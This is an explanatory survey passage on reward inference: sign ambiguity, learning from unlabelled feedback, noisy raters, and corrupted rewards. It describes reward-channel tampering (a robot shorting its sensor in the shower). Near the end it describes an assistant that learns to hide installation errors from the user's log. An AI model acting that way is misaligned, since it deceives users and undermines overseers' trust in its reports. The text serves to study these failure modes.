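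The assumption is just as necessary in longer tasks, although reversing the signs of both the reward function and beta no longer leaves behavior exactly the same. With the reward function −R and a beta of −1, a woman who expects to act well later would stay in L half the time, instead of 29 percent of the time. For her behavior to stay the same, she would also have to expect to act badly later. But another reward function, which gives her −0.9 for leaving L and −1.9 for each step she stays in R, reproduces all her frequencies with a beta of −1. A learner that allows negative values of beta therefore can't tell whether she likes or dislikes being in R.

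Noise also can't explain mistakes that go mostly in one direction. Shah and colleagues point out that a learner using a noisy model can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong specific bias may be worse. If the learner assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasure, it may infer that he enjoys long nights of writing and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

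### Better than random

A much weaker assumption is that the demonstrator does better than someone who picks actions at random. We can check which reward functions satisfy this assumption for the woman in the two rooms when she starts in L.

| Reward function | Her return | Return from random actions | Better than random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward R | 9 | 2.25 | Yes |
| Opposite reward −R | −9 | −2.25 | No |
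| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 for each action she was seen to take | 10 | 5 | Yes |

Suppose we assume that the demonstrations earn a higher return than random behavior. Negating a reward function R negates both returns, so whenever they differ, exactly one of R and −R satisfies the assumption. The assumption therefore rules out half of the possible reward functions and determines the sign. It also rules out the zero reward, because nothing can do better than random when every return is zero.

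The last row is the reward function from the greedy pair, which makes every observed action perfect, and it passes easily. If the woman sometimes wandered back to L to look for keys she had left somewhere else, this reward function would give her 1 for doing so, and a program trained on it would look for the keys too. So the learner can use "better than random" to determine the sign of the reward, but not to separate what she wants from what she does by mistake.

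The assumption can hold for someone's behaviour as a whole and fail for particular decisions. In an example from Kőszegi and Rabin, a woman sees a coin land heads three times. She then chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. Her bet is worth $102.50 on average and the other is worth $105, so she does worse than if she had picked between them at random, which would have earned her $103.75 on average.

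*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, a learning method built on this assumption. D-REX trains a program to copy the demonstrator, then makes the copy worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones, at several noise levels. If the demonstrator is better than random, more noise should mean worse behaviour, so D-REX can rank episodes by noise level without any human judgments. It then fits a reward function that gives higher returns to the less noisy episodes, and trains a new program to maximise it.

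Brown and colleagues note that a reward function that respects a strict ranking can't be zero everywhere. It also can't be −R if the ranking is right. They prove that each randomly chosen comparison halves the remaining ambiguity on average, so seven would remove about 99 percent. But the comparisons in D-REX all favour behaviour closer to the demonstrator's, rather than being chosen at random. A reward of 1 for each action that matches the demonstrator's satisfies them all, because more noise means fewer matches. The ranking alone therefore can't explain how a program could learn to do better than the demonstrator.

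Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained programs. The programs trained with D-REX outperformed the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (robot) | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 |
| HalfCheetah (robot) | 187.7 | 972.9 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216.0 | 7,220.0 |
| Breakout | 59.0 | 94.7 |
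| Seaquest | 720.0 | 801.0 |
| Pong | 14.0 | −9.5 |

(The other three games were Enduro, Space Invaders and Q*bert. In Q*bert, D-REX scored 22,543.8 against a best demonstration of 850, by exploiting a known loophole in the game.)

The network seems to have picked up features that become rarer as noise increases, such as distance travelled, and extrapolated from them to behaviour better than any it had seen. That depends on how the network generalises, which is a further assumption about the reward. Brown and colleagues also prove that a learner is sure to beat the demonstrator if, roughly, the demonstrator is far enough from optimal and the error in the learned reward is small. With a discount factor of 0.99, even an error of 0.01 per state means the demonstrator's return must be more than 2 below the best possible for the guarantee to hold.

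These demonstrators were better than random because their programs had trained on the true score. Brown and colleagues checked whether more noise made the copies steadily worse, and it mostly did. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex domains, and proposes a method that doesn't assume it does. The method learns from demonstrators of different abilities and infers how expert each of them is. This mix of abilities is probably closer to real data, but such a method still needs some premise about which demonstrators are the experts, because the mirrored account ranks the best demonstrator as the worst.

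### Good at tasks where we know the goal

Kőszegi and Rabin identify people's mistakes using cases where we know what they are trying to do. If we assume that the woman prefers more money whatever the coin does, her bet on tails after three heads shows that she thinks tails is due. Suppose she then chooses between two gambles over fruit, again after three heads. The first gives her 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails, and the second gives her 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. She picks the first. Since she expects tails, we can infer that she prefers oranges to apples. A learner that ignored her mistaken belief would struggle to explain why she turned down the extra fruit.

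Knowing that she wants money settles the sign, because under the mirrored planner she would throw money away. Applying this to her fruit choices requires another assumption, that she plans the same way in both tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may well have different biases in different areas of life.

"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" tested whether a program could learn a person's biases instead of assuming them. Its simulated demonstrators moved around small grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, some took long detours to avoid temptation, and some were over- or underconfident about where their steps would take them. There were twelve demonstrators in all, including an optimal one and a noisy version of each type. The program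 modeled the demonstrator's planning with a neural network, which it adjusted until the network reproduced the demonstrations.

One version of the learner was given 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, learned the planner from them, and then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. A second version had no known rewards to learn from. It started with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The researchers also ran the second version without this starting point. They scored each learner by the true reward an optimal program would earn using that learner's inferred rewards.

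| What the learner assumed or knew | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% |
| Demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Some rewards known, planner learned | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what we would expect from the impossibility result. Without the starting point, training the planner and the rewards alternately did no better than training them together, scoring −3.9 percent. Scores near zero suggest that the learned rewards were mostly unrelated to the true ones rather than reversed, so they resemble the indifferent pair more than the mirrored one.

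The learner without the starting point still predicted behaviour best. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls in the grids, it predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the same method with the starting point. Its planner and rewards only had to produce the right actions in combination, so it could predict well even though its rewards were practically useless. Judging these learners by how well they predicted behaviour in new environments would therefore have led to choosing the wrong one for recovering rewards.

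Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two successful versions because a neural network plans imprecisely. With an optimal demonstrator, a learner that used an exact planning calculation reached 98.1 percent, while the versions with learned planners reached between 86 and 89 percent. The exact calculation also did better with most of the biased demonstrators when they weren't noisy, but it reached only 8.7 percent with the plain Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which is noisy. All of these results came from simulations with biases that the researchers had programmed.

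A bias can even help a learner that knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person always moves away from a dangerous hole, whichever reward is larger, so her path reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward. The learner can infer her preference from her path, but only if it already knows that she is an optimist heading for what she wants.

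## Why high ratings must be assumed to mark good actions

Suppose the woman in the two-room example has two unmarked buttons, one blue and one green, and presses one after each move the program makes. She presses blue when the program leaves L or stays in R, and green when it stays in L or leaves R. If blue means "correct", she wants the program in R, but if green does, she wants it in L. Both readings fit every press, so the program can't determine which is right, however many presses it observes.

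This is the same symmetry as the one between a planner and its mirror image, with the woman's way of giving feedback in place of her planner. It also applies to numerical ratings, since someone who likes an action and gives good actions a 5 produces the same rating as someone who dislikes it and gives bad actions a 5. We rarely notice this because nearly everyone agrees that high numbers mean good, but the learner gets that convention from its designers, not from the ratings.

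### Working out what the signals mean

A learner can sometimes work out the convention for itself. Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), describe a robot in a T-shaped world. It can move up and down the trunk and left and right along the bar. The user wants it to go to the left end of the bar, but the robot knows only that the goal is one of the two ends. After each move the user sends one of two signals, A or B. One means the move was correct and the other means it wasn't, but the robot doesn't know which is which.

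| Move | Signal received | Meaning if the goal is the left end | Meaning if the goal is the right end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the bar | A | correct | incorrect |
| Right along the bar | B | incorrect | correct |
| Up the trunk | A | correct | correct |
| Down the trunk | B | incorrect | incorrect |

If the robot only moves left and right, it can't tell whether A means "correct" and the goal is on the left, or B means "correct" and the goal is on the right. The program in the two rooms has the same problem. If the robot only moves up and down, it learns that A means "correct", because going up is correct for both goals, but it doesn't learn whether the goal is on the left or the right.

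After making all four moves, the robot can work out both the goal and what the signals mean. If the goal were the right end, A would have to mean "correct" after a move up and "incorrect" after a move left. Each signal has a single meaning only if the goal is the left end. The robot therefore needs to assume that the user keeps the same code throughout, but it doesn't need to know the code in advance.

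The same idea works with more goals and noisier signals. For each possible goal, the robot labels each signal it has received as that goal implies. It then checks how well a classifier trained on the other signals predicts each signal's label. A wrong goal mixes up the labels, so the predictions get worse. The robot commits to a goal only when that goal's score is more than nine times that of every rival. Two goals that are mirror images always score the same, so the robot would never commit to either.

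Not knowing the code also changes where the robot should explore. If it knew that A meant "correct", it could go straight to the bar, where the two goals require different moves. Without that knowledge, it has to explore the trunk as well, even though exploring the trunk alone gives it no information about the goal.

### When the mirror image is missing

The robot in the T succeeds because its list of possible tasks is short. Suppose the user might also want the robot to get as far as possible from the left end. Moving right and down would then be correct, and moving left and up would be incorrect. A user who wanted this and sent A for "incorrect" would send exactly the signals in the table. If the robot had this task on its list, two interpretations would still fit the signals even after all four moves.

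So unlabelled feedback leaves the sign undetermined only if the possible tasks include the reverse of the true one, in which every correct action is incorrect and every incorrect action correct. Grizou and colleagues leave open how symmetries among the tasks affect learning, but this condition follows from how the robot scores its goals.

Grizou's thesis, *Learning from unlabeled interaction frames* (2014), describes a similar puzzle. You are in a labyrinth with several doors, one of which hides treasure, and you may open only one. An old man who knows the right door tells you which way to turn at each junction, but you don't know his words for "left" and "right". In most labyrinths, enough of his directions will fit only one door. But if the left half of the labyrinth mirrors the right half, every direction he gives fits two doors, one for each translation.

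Grizou (2019), in *The Open Vault Challenge*, turned the idea into a game in which players try to crack a vault with a four-digit code. The screen highlights some digits in yellow and others in grey, and the user presses a button for the colour of the digit she has in mind. In the harder version, the vault starts with no information about which buttons mean yellow. Grizou invites readers to enter 0000 while thinking of the central button as yellow and the others as grey, and then to try again with the colours reversed. Both conventions can work as long as no other digit is always the opposite colour to 0, because such a digit could not be distinguished from 0.

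Grizou and colleagues tested their method in a grid of 25 squares, any of which could be the goal. The robot could move in four directions or stay put. In any square other than the goal, at most two of these five actions are on a shortest route, so the mirror image of a goal would make at least three of them correct. None of the 25 goals does that, so none is the mirror image of another.

With artificial signals, the results depended mostly on how cleanly the two kinds of signal could be separated. Grizou and colleagues measured this as the accuracy a classifier would reach if it had labels. Above 90 percent accuracy, the robot completed more than 30 tasks on average in 500 steps, but below 60 percent it couldn't identify even one task with confidence. The robot misidentified the first task only nine times in all the simulated experiments. Always heading for the most likely goal worked poorly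 because it rarely gave the robot the information it needed to rule out the other goals.

They then replaced the artificial signals with brain activity recorded in an earlier study, in which people watched a device move on a screen and silently judged each move. Brain activity after a correct move differs from activity after an incorrect one, but a system usually needs 30 to 40 minutes of labelled examples from a person before it can tell them apart. With these recordings, the robot always identified the first task correctly. Systems calibrated on 200 to 400 labelled examples got the first task right between 23 and 76 percent of the time, depending on the quality of the signals and the amount of calibration.

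Surprisingly, a learner without labels made fewer mistakes than one with them. Grizou and colleagues explain that the calibrated systems never updated their classifiers after calibration, while their own system did so at every step. Their system was also faster. In one run it had identified its first task by step 85, when the comparison system still had more than 300 steps of calibration left.

Small live experiments were also encouraging. In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014), four users steered an agent to a target using their brain signals, without calibration. Eight users did something similar in *Exploiting task constraints for self-calibrated brain-machine interface control using error-related potentials*.

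A more recent system searches a continuous range of possibilities. Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025), in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, asked 29 people to keep a face in mind while looking at a series of other faces. For each candidate face, their method calculates the distance to every face shown and checks how well the brain signals predict those distances. Based on a separate study with 53 people, they report that the method generated faces indistinguishable from the target.

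Mirror images are possible here too. If all the faces shown lay on a straight line between two candidates, a face closer to one would be farther from the other by the same amount, and the signals would predict both sets of distances equally well. But each face is a point in a 512-dimensional space, so a varied set of faces is unlikely to lie on such a line.

### Behaviour that is known to be bad

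How often each signal occurs can also reveal what it means. If a user approves of at most two actions in five, a robot that moves at random will mostly be wrong, so the more common signal probably means "incorrect". Some brain-computer interfaces for typing rely on a similar ratio. In a common design, only one event in six produces the brain response that marks the desired letter. Grizou and colleagues describe methods that sort unlabelled signals into clusters, then use a known, uneven ratio to decide what each cluster means. These methods can't help the woman with the two buttons, because half of all random moves are correct whichever of the two rooms she prefers.

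Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) develop a general method along these lines in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*. In each round the learner sees a situation, picks an action and receives some feedback, such as a gesture or a brain signal. Each round also has a reward of 1 or 0, which the learner never sees. The learner looks for a policy and a decoder, a rule that turns feedback into a guess about the reward. It scores each policy-decoder pair by how much more decoded reward the policy earns than a policy known to be bad, such as choosing actions at random.

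They assume that the feedback depends only on the reward. The score is then

[V(policy) − V(bad policy)] × slope,

where V is the average true reward, and the slope is the average decoded reward after a true reward of 1 minus the average after a true reward of 0. A good decoder has a slope close to 1 and a reversed one has a slope close to −1.

The product is positive if the policy is better than the bad policy and the decoder is right, or if the policy is worse and the decoder is reversed. Suppose the bad policy chooses at random among ten answers, one of which is right, so it earns 0.1 on average. The best policy with a perfect decoder scores (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. The worst policy with a reversed decoder scores (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The correct decoder scores higher because random choice earns much closer to the worst possible reward than to the best.

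With only two possible answers, random choice earns 0.5 under both readings of the ratings. Xie and colleagues point out that random choice then never scores low enough to show which reading is right.

An experiment tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The learner had to name the digit in each image. It then received an image of a 1 if it was right and an image of a 0 if it was wrong, without knowing what either image meant. From 60,000 examples, it learned to name 82.2 percent of digits correctly. A learner that saw the rewards reached 85.6 percent, and one trained on the correct answers reached 90.6 percent.

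Xie and colleagues show that sorting the feedback into groups while ignoring the actions that led to it fails in general. It works in the experiment above because all the feedback there consists of zeros and ones. Suppose instead that a right answer brings an image of a 7 and a wrong answer brings an image of any other digit. A learner that guesses at random is right a tenth of the time, so it sees all ten digits equally often. It would see the same mixture if 3 marked a right answer. To find out which digit marks a right answer, the learner has to look at which answers each digit follows.

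### Feedback that also depends on the action

Real feedback often contains information about the action itself. If a program guesses the number someone is thinking of and shows it on a screen, her brain responds to seeing the number as well as to whether it is right. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to such cases and separates two steps that the earlier version combined. The learner first finds the reward up to its sign, then determines the sign.

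The paper first shows why the sign must be determined in a separate step. For any environment, we can construct a partner in which rewards of 0 and 1 are swapped. The feedback is swapped too, so what followed a reward of 1 now follows a reward of 0, and vice versa. (The paper's description omits the swap in feedback, but its conclusion requires it.) The learner sees the same feedback after every action in both environments, even though it should avoid in one the actions it should take in the other.

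To find the reward up to its sign, the learner trains two functions for each action. One predicts the reward from the situation, and the other decodes it from the feedback. If it only rewarded agreement between them, both could output 0 all the time. So the training also pushes the functions to disagree when the learner pairs a situation with feedback from another round. For a given action, this amounts to maximising a quantity proportional to

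(f₁ − f₀) × (ψ₁ − ψ₀),

where f₁ and f₀ are the average predictions when the true reward is 1 and 0, and ψ₁ and ψ₀ are the average decoded rewards in the same two cases. Reversing both functions changes the sign of both brackets, so the product stays the same.

The learner then needs a baseline policy whose success rate with each action is known to differ from one half by at least some margin, and someone has to know whether it is above or below. Suppose the person thinks of 7, 8 or 9 and the program guesses at random. When the program shows a 7, it is right about a third of the time, so the average decoded reward for showing a 7 should be about one third. If the average is about two thirds instead, the learner has the sign wrong and reverses the decoder. It has to repeat this check for each number because it learns a separate decoder for each.

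Xie and colleagues tried this on more than 200 classification datasets. The feedback was a pair of numbers, the learner's own answer and the reward, but the learner wasn't told what either number meant. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Method | All 271 datasets | 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learner that sees the rewards | 58.0 | 58.4 |
| 2022 method | 35.7 | 50.1 |
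| Always the same answer | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| 2021 method | 15.7 | 11.9 |

The larger datasets matter because the guarantee about the sign holds only with enough data. With too few examples, the average can fall on the wrong side of one half by chance, and the learner then optimizes for wrong answers.

In a simulation of the number-guessing game, software generated brain scans based on real human data. With three numbers to choose from, the 2022 method guessed correctly 89.1 percent of the time when the feedback had 1 percent noise and 64.3 percent of the time when it had 10 percent. The 2021 method stayed at about a third, the rate expected by chance.

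These learners don't have to be told what a particular signal means, but they do require some information about what the person wants. Someone who is amused by wrong guesses and wants to see more of them would be pleased by random guesses two times out of three. A learner built on the assumption that random guesses are mostly bad would interpret that amusement as disapproval and annoy the person by guessing the right number every time.

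### Several raters

Perhaps we could avoid such assumptions by collecting ratings from several people and seeing who agrees with whom. Suppose three raters answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response is acceptable. They are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. The learner sees their answers but not the correct ones.

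Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. The first two therefore agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 percent of questions. If they were right only 10 and 20 percent of the time, they would agree on 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8, which is also 74 percent.

| Pair of raters | Agreement with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 | Agreement with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 74% | 74% |
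| First and third | 66% | 66% |
| Second and third | 62% | 62% |

If we also reverse every true answer, so that the true answer is yes for 40 percent of questions instead of 60 percent, every combination of three answers, not just every pair, has the same probability as before. For example, all three answers are yes on 0.6 × 0.504 + 0.4 × 0.006 = 30.5 percent of questions in both cases.

Agreement still reveals a lot. For each rater, let e be twice the accuracy minus 1, so that e is 1 for someone who is always right, 0 for someone who guesses and −1 for someone who is always wrong. Twice a pair's agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their values of e. This gives

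e₁ × e₂ = 0.48, e₁ × e₃ = 0.32 and e₂ × e₃ = 0.24.

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives e₁² = 0.64, so e₁ is either 0.8, which makes the other two 0.6 and 0.4, or −0.8, which makes them −0.6 and −0.4. The learner can therefore work out the raters' accuracies, except that all three signs might be reversed. Two raters would not be enough even for this, because many pairs of accuracies have a product of 0.48.

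In 1979, Dawid and Skene set out a model of this kind for errors in patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the truth is unknown. Programs that fit such models often start from the majority vote, which favours the interpretation in which most raters are better than chance.

That assumption is enough to choose between the two readings. With an odd number of raters, none exactly at chance, most raters beat chance in one reading and most do worse than chance in the other. A minority of the raters can still be worse than chance. For example, raters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would appear as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 in the reversed reading, where only one beats chance.

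If the assumption is false, though, the learner interprets the ratings backwards. Suppose a question misleads most people, and three raters are right 90, 40 and 30 percent of the time. The learner estimates their accuracies as 10, 60 and 70 percent, so it treats the only reliable rater as the least reliable and reverses all her answers. Knowing that this particular rater beats chance would have prevented the error. Raters who make the same mistakes cause a different problem, because the calculation counts their shared errors as evidence of accuracy. This is a concern with AI judges.

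### How many wrong labels a learner can tolerate

Few raters reverse every mark, but many make mistakes. Suppose a rater marks each result as good (1) or bad (0) and gives the wrong mark with probability ε, whatever the result. If the learner takes the marks at face value, the average mark is 1 − ε for good results and ε for bad ones, so the slope in Xie and colleagues' 2021 formula is 1 − 2ε.

One action might turn out well 80 percent of the time and another 40 percent of the time, but the learner sees only how often the rater marks each one as good.

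| Share of wrong marks (ε) | Better action marked good | Worse action marked good | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 0.1 | 74% | 42% | 32 points |
| 0.3 | 62% | 46% | 16 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 38% | 54% | −16 points |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | −40 points |

When the error rate is below one half, wrong marks shrink the difference between the two actions' ratings but don't reverse it. At an error rate of 0.3, the learner needs roughly six times as much data as it would with no mistakes. At one half, the marks carry no information about which action is better, so more data doesn't help. Above one half, the worse action looks better, and more data makes the learner more likely to rank the actions in the wrong order.

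To rank the two actions correctly, the learner only needs to know that ε is below one half. If the learner knew that ε was 1, it could reverse every mark, and the rater would be as useful as a perfect one. But if the learner doesn't know which side of one half ε is on, marks of 62 and 46 percent could mean either that ε is 0.3 and the first action is better, or that ε is 0.7 and the first action is worse.

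### Checking a few answers

It doesn't take many known answers to settle the sign. Suppose we know that a rater is right either 70 percent of the time or 30 percent of the time, and we consider both equally likely. We give her questions we already know the answers to. Each correct answer is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if she is the good rater, and each wrong answer is less likely by the same factor. Only the lead of right answers over wrong ones matters:

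odds that she is the good rater = (7/3)^(right answers − wrong answers).

A lead of five gives odds of 69 to 1, and a lead of six gives 161 to 1. To reach 99 to 1, we need a lead of about 5.4. The good rater's lead grows by 0.4 per question on average (0.7 − 0.3), so this takes about 14 questions, of which she would get about 10 right and 4 wrong. Sometimes the result will be less clear and we will have to ask a few more. If we keep going until one side leads by six, we need about 15 questions on average.

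The number of checks we need depends on how far the rater is from chance. Telling a rater who is right 90 percent of the time from one who is right 10 percent of the time takes three or four checks. Telling 51 percent from 49 percent takes thousands (about 5,700 for odds of 99 to 1), but there is less reason to check a rater this close to chance, since her ratings contain hardly any information.

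Checks are even more efficient with several raters. The three raters above are either all as good as they seem or all reversed, so checking any one of them shows which is true of all three. If all three answer a single checked question correctly, the odds are 9 × 4 × 7/3 = 84 to 1 that they are not reversed.

A known reward can also establish what a teacher's signals mean. In Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, a robot sees gestures that each stand for an action, but doesn't know which. It does understand a reward function or "correct" and "wrong" signals. By seeing which actions turn out well when the teacher makes a gesture, the robot learns what the gesture means and can then use it to learn faster.

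We can often look up facts, but to check whether we understand someone's ratings, we need cases where we already know what she wants. She would presumably rather not break her leg, so if she gives a broken leg a 5 out of 5, we have probably misunderstood her scale. This check still assumes something about her that the ratings can't show, but few people would dispute it. The learner can then apply the same reading of the scale to harder cases, as long as she uses the scale in the same way there.

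### A reversed sign in practice

The sign can also go wrong after people have given their ratings. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an accident that happened while researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in a more positive tone. People chose the best of four samples, and the researchers trained the model to produce text they would prefer. A second term, the KL penalty, kept the text readable by discouraging the model from drifting too far from how it wrote before this training.

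During a rewrite of the code, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. OpenAI explains that a reversed reward normally leads to nonsense, but this time the bug had reversed the KL penalty as well. Presumably the penalty was part of the total reward, so the first flip reversed it and the second restored it:

| Version | What training maximises | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| As intended | rating − penalty | fluent text that people like |
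| Whole reward flipped | −rating + penalty | gibberish |
| Penalty flipped back | −rating − penalty | fluent text that people dislike |

OpenAI had instructed labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only that kind of text. OpenAI called the bug remarkable because it produced "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The labellers correctly gave low ratings to text they considered bad, and more of the same ratings would only have pushed the model further in the wrong direction. Anyone who read a few samples would have seen the problem at once, but the researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They later suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop production by pulling a cord.

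## When the assumption holds overall but fails in places

A learner may know that high ratings mark good actions and still be badly wrong about particular cases. A rater who gives the wrong mark at random 30 percent of the time only slows learning down. The errors in this section recur in the same cases, so more data won't average them out. A program that searches for the highest-rated action is also quite likely to choose one whose rating is too high.

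### Ratings that are wrong in a few places

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower. The paper models this with a corruption function for each state that turns the true reward into the observed one. In the shower, the function turns every reward into 1, the maximum, and in most other states it changes nothing.

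Everitt and colleagues measure a policy by its regret, meaning how much less true reward it earns than the best policy. They prove that if every corruption function is possible, then for any policy, some combination of true rewards and corruption leads to at least half the regret that the worst policy could have. The proof uses the sign symmetry, with 1 minus the reward in place of the negated reward because rewards here lie between 0 and 1.

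Suppose the sensor in the two-room example shows 1 for each step in R and 0 for each step in L. The readings may be correct, or they may be reversed in both rooms. Compared with the best policy, a program that spends a share x of its time in R loses 1 − x reward per step if the readings are correct and x if they are reversed. In at least one of these cases, it loses at least one half per step, while the worst policy loses 1.

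To escape this result, Everitt and colleagues assume that the designers have made some states safe, and that at most q of the others are corrupt. Even then, a program that maximises its rating can do badly. Suppose five rooms have ratings of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and up to two of the ratings are wrong. The program settles in the fifth room. But the true rewards of the first and fifth rooms might be 1 and 0.2, in which case it gets 0.8 less reward per step than it would in the first room. With 100 rooms rated from 0.01 to 1, it could lose 0.99 per step in the same way, even though 98 of the ratings are right.

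A program that treats the ratings as evidence about the reward, rather than maximising them, has the same problem. It still eventually ranks one room highest, and its observations don't rule out that this room's rating is wrong.

Optimising less hard helps more. A quantilising program visits every state, then picks at random among those rated above some threshold. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt and good states are common, it loses at most about 0.06 reward per step. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid with four goals worth 0.9 and one fake goal that was rated 1 but worth 0. A standard learning program earned about 0.009 per step because it spent nearly all its time on the fake goal. The quantilising program earned between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one real goal, it earned between 0.05 and 0.38, so the method depends on good states far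 outnumbering corrupt ones.

### Rating one place from another

The robot learns about the shower only while standing in it, where the short circuit affects the feedback it gets. If it could ask someone in the kitchen about robots standing in showers, the short circuit wouldn't affect her answer. Everitt and colleagues call this kind of answer decoupled feedback.

Suppose there are two rooms, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the ratings the program receives there.

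| What the program can get ratings for | Ratings received in L | Ratings received in R | True rewards (L, R) that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the room it is in | L is 0 | R is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both rooms | L is 0, R is 1 | L is 0, R is 1 | (0, 1) |

When the program can get ratings of both rooms from either one, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean that both rooms corrupt ratings, which the assumption rules out. Here the two sets of ratings happen to agree. If they had disagreed about L, the program couldn't have determined which set was correct.

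Everitt and colleagues' guarantee requires that the program can get ratings of each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states, where q is the number of corrupt states. For example, if two states are corrupt and the program gets ratings from five, at least three of the ratings are correct, so the majority is correct.

Comparing ratings received in different places works for errors that come from the place where the program receives the rating, such as a wet sensor. It doesn't work for errors in the rater's judgment, because someone who is wrong about showers will be wrong about them in every room. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such errors probably need different assumptions. They also regard demonstrations as a borderline case, because a person's action in one state mostly reveals how she compares the states she can soon reach from there. A robot that misperceives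 her in that state may have no other state in which to check.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who have to guess at some of what they are rating. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software while the user sees only a log, and the assistant can hide error messages from that log.

Suppose, for example, that the installation works half the time. A working program is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −6, because she doesn't know she has to fix it. Leaving the computer alone is worth 0. When the log is empty, she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10 percent chance that it hid a failure, so she values an empty log at −0.6.

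| Plan | True average return | Average return as she judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Don't install | 0 | −0.6 |
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |

A learner that assumes she sees everything will infer the right-hand column from her comparisons, and a program trained on that column will hide errors. Showing errors would look better to her only if she suspected a hidden failure behind more than two-thirds of empty logs.

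Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The trained policy looks better to the user than the best policy does, and it makes her overestimate its results more. The definition doesn't depend on what the assistant intends.

A suspicious user creates the opposite problem. Suppose an assistant can install a program silently, which is worth 6 to the user if it succeeds, or with a long log that she would rather not read, which is worth 5. If she thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean that the installation succeeded or that the assistant did nothing, she values it at 3, so the trained assistant will print the long log. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The policy reduces how much the user underestimates its results, but leaves her worse off. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the weekly meeting going over last week's work and leaves no time to plan what to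 do next.

They prove that when training on such feedback leads to a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy doesn't look best to the rater, the trained policy must show at least one of these two faults. (The proof assumes that what she sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness.) It rests on an identity:

apparent return − true return = average overestimate − average underestimate.

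The trained policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return. Apparent return minus true return is therefore larger for the trained policy, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation.

### What the rater's beliefs reveal

A learner given the user's beliefs on seeing each log could interpret her comparisons correctly. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons would then determine the return of every possible episode, up to changes that don't affect her answers. These changes are adding a constant to every return and changing the returns in a way that averages to zero, under her beliefs, for every log she could see.

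For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If the person comparing logs thinks the two settings are equally likely, her comparisons determine only the average of their returns, which is 6. Returns of 106 for success with errors hidden and −94 for success without hiding them fit her comparisons just as well. A learner that inferred those returns would hide errors even though it modelled her beliefs perfectly. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best even in the original environment.

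How much ambiguity remains depends on the case. In the full version of their example with the long log, Lang and colleagues find that her comparisons and beliefs determine every return up to the constant.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that people judge by features, since nobody has a full probability distribution in mind over everything a computer might have done. In one example, a person rates code by whether it is valid, simple, free of syntax errors and free of security holes. She might give a valid program 3 points because she missed a security hole in it. If she never notices a hole in any program, her ratings don't show how she feels about holes, and a return function that rewards them fits all her ratings.

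The learner can correct this error with one more rating. If the rater gives −7 to an otherwise identical program because she notices its hole, then a hole lowers the rating by 10 points, and the first program should also have got −7. This works only if the learner knows which hole she noticed and which she missed.

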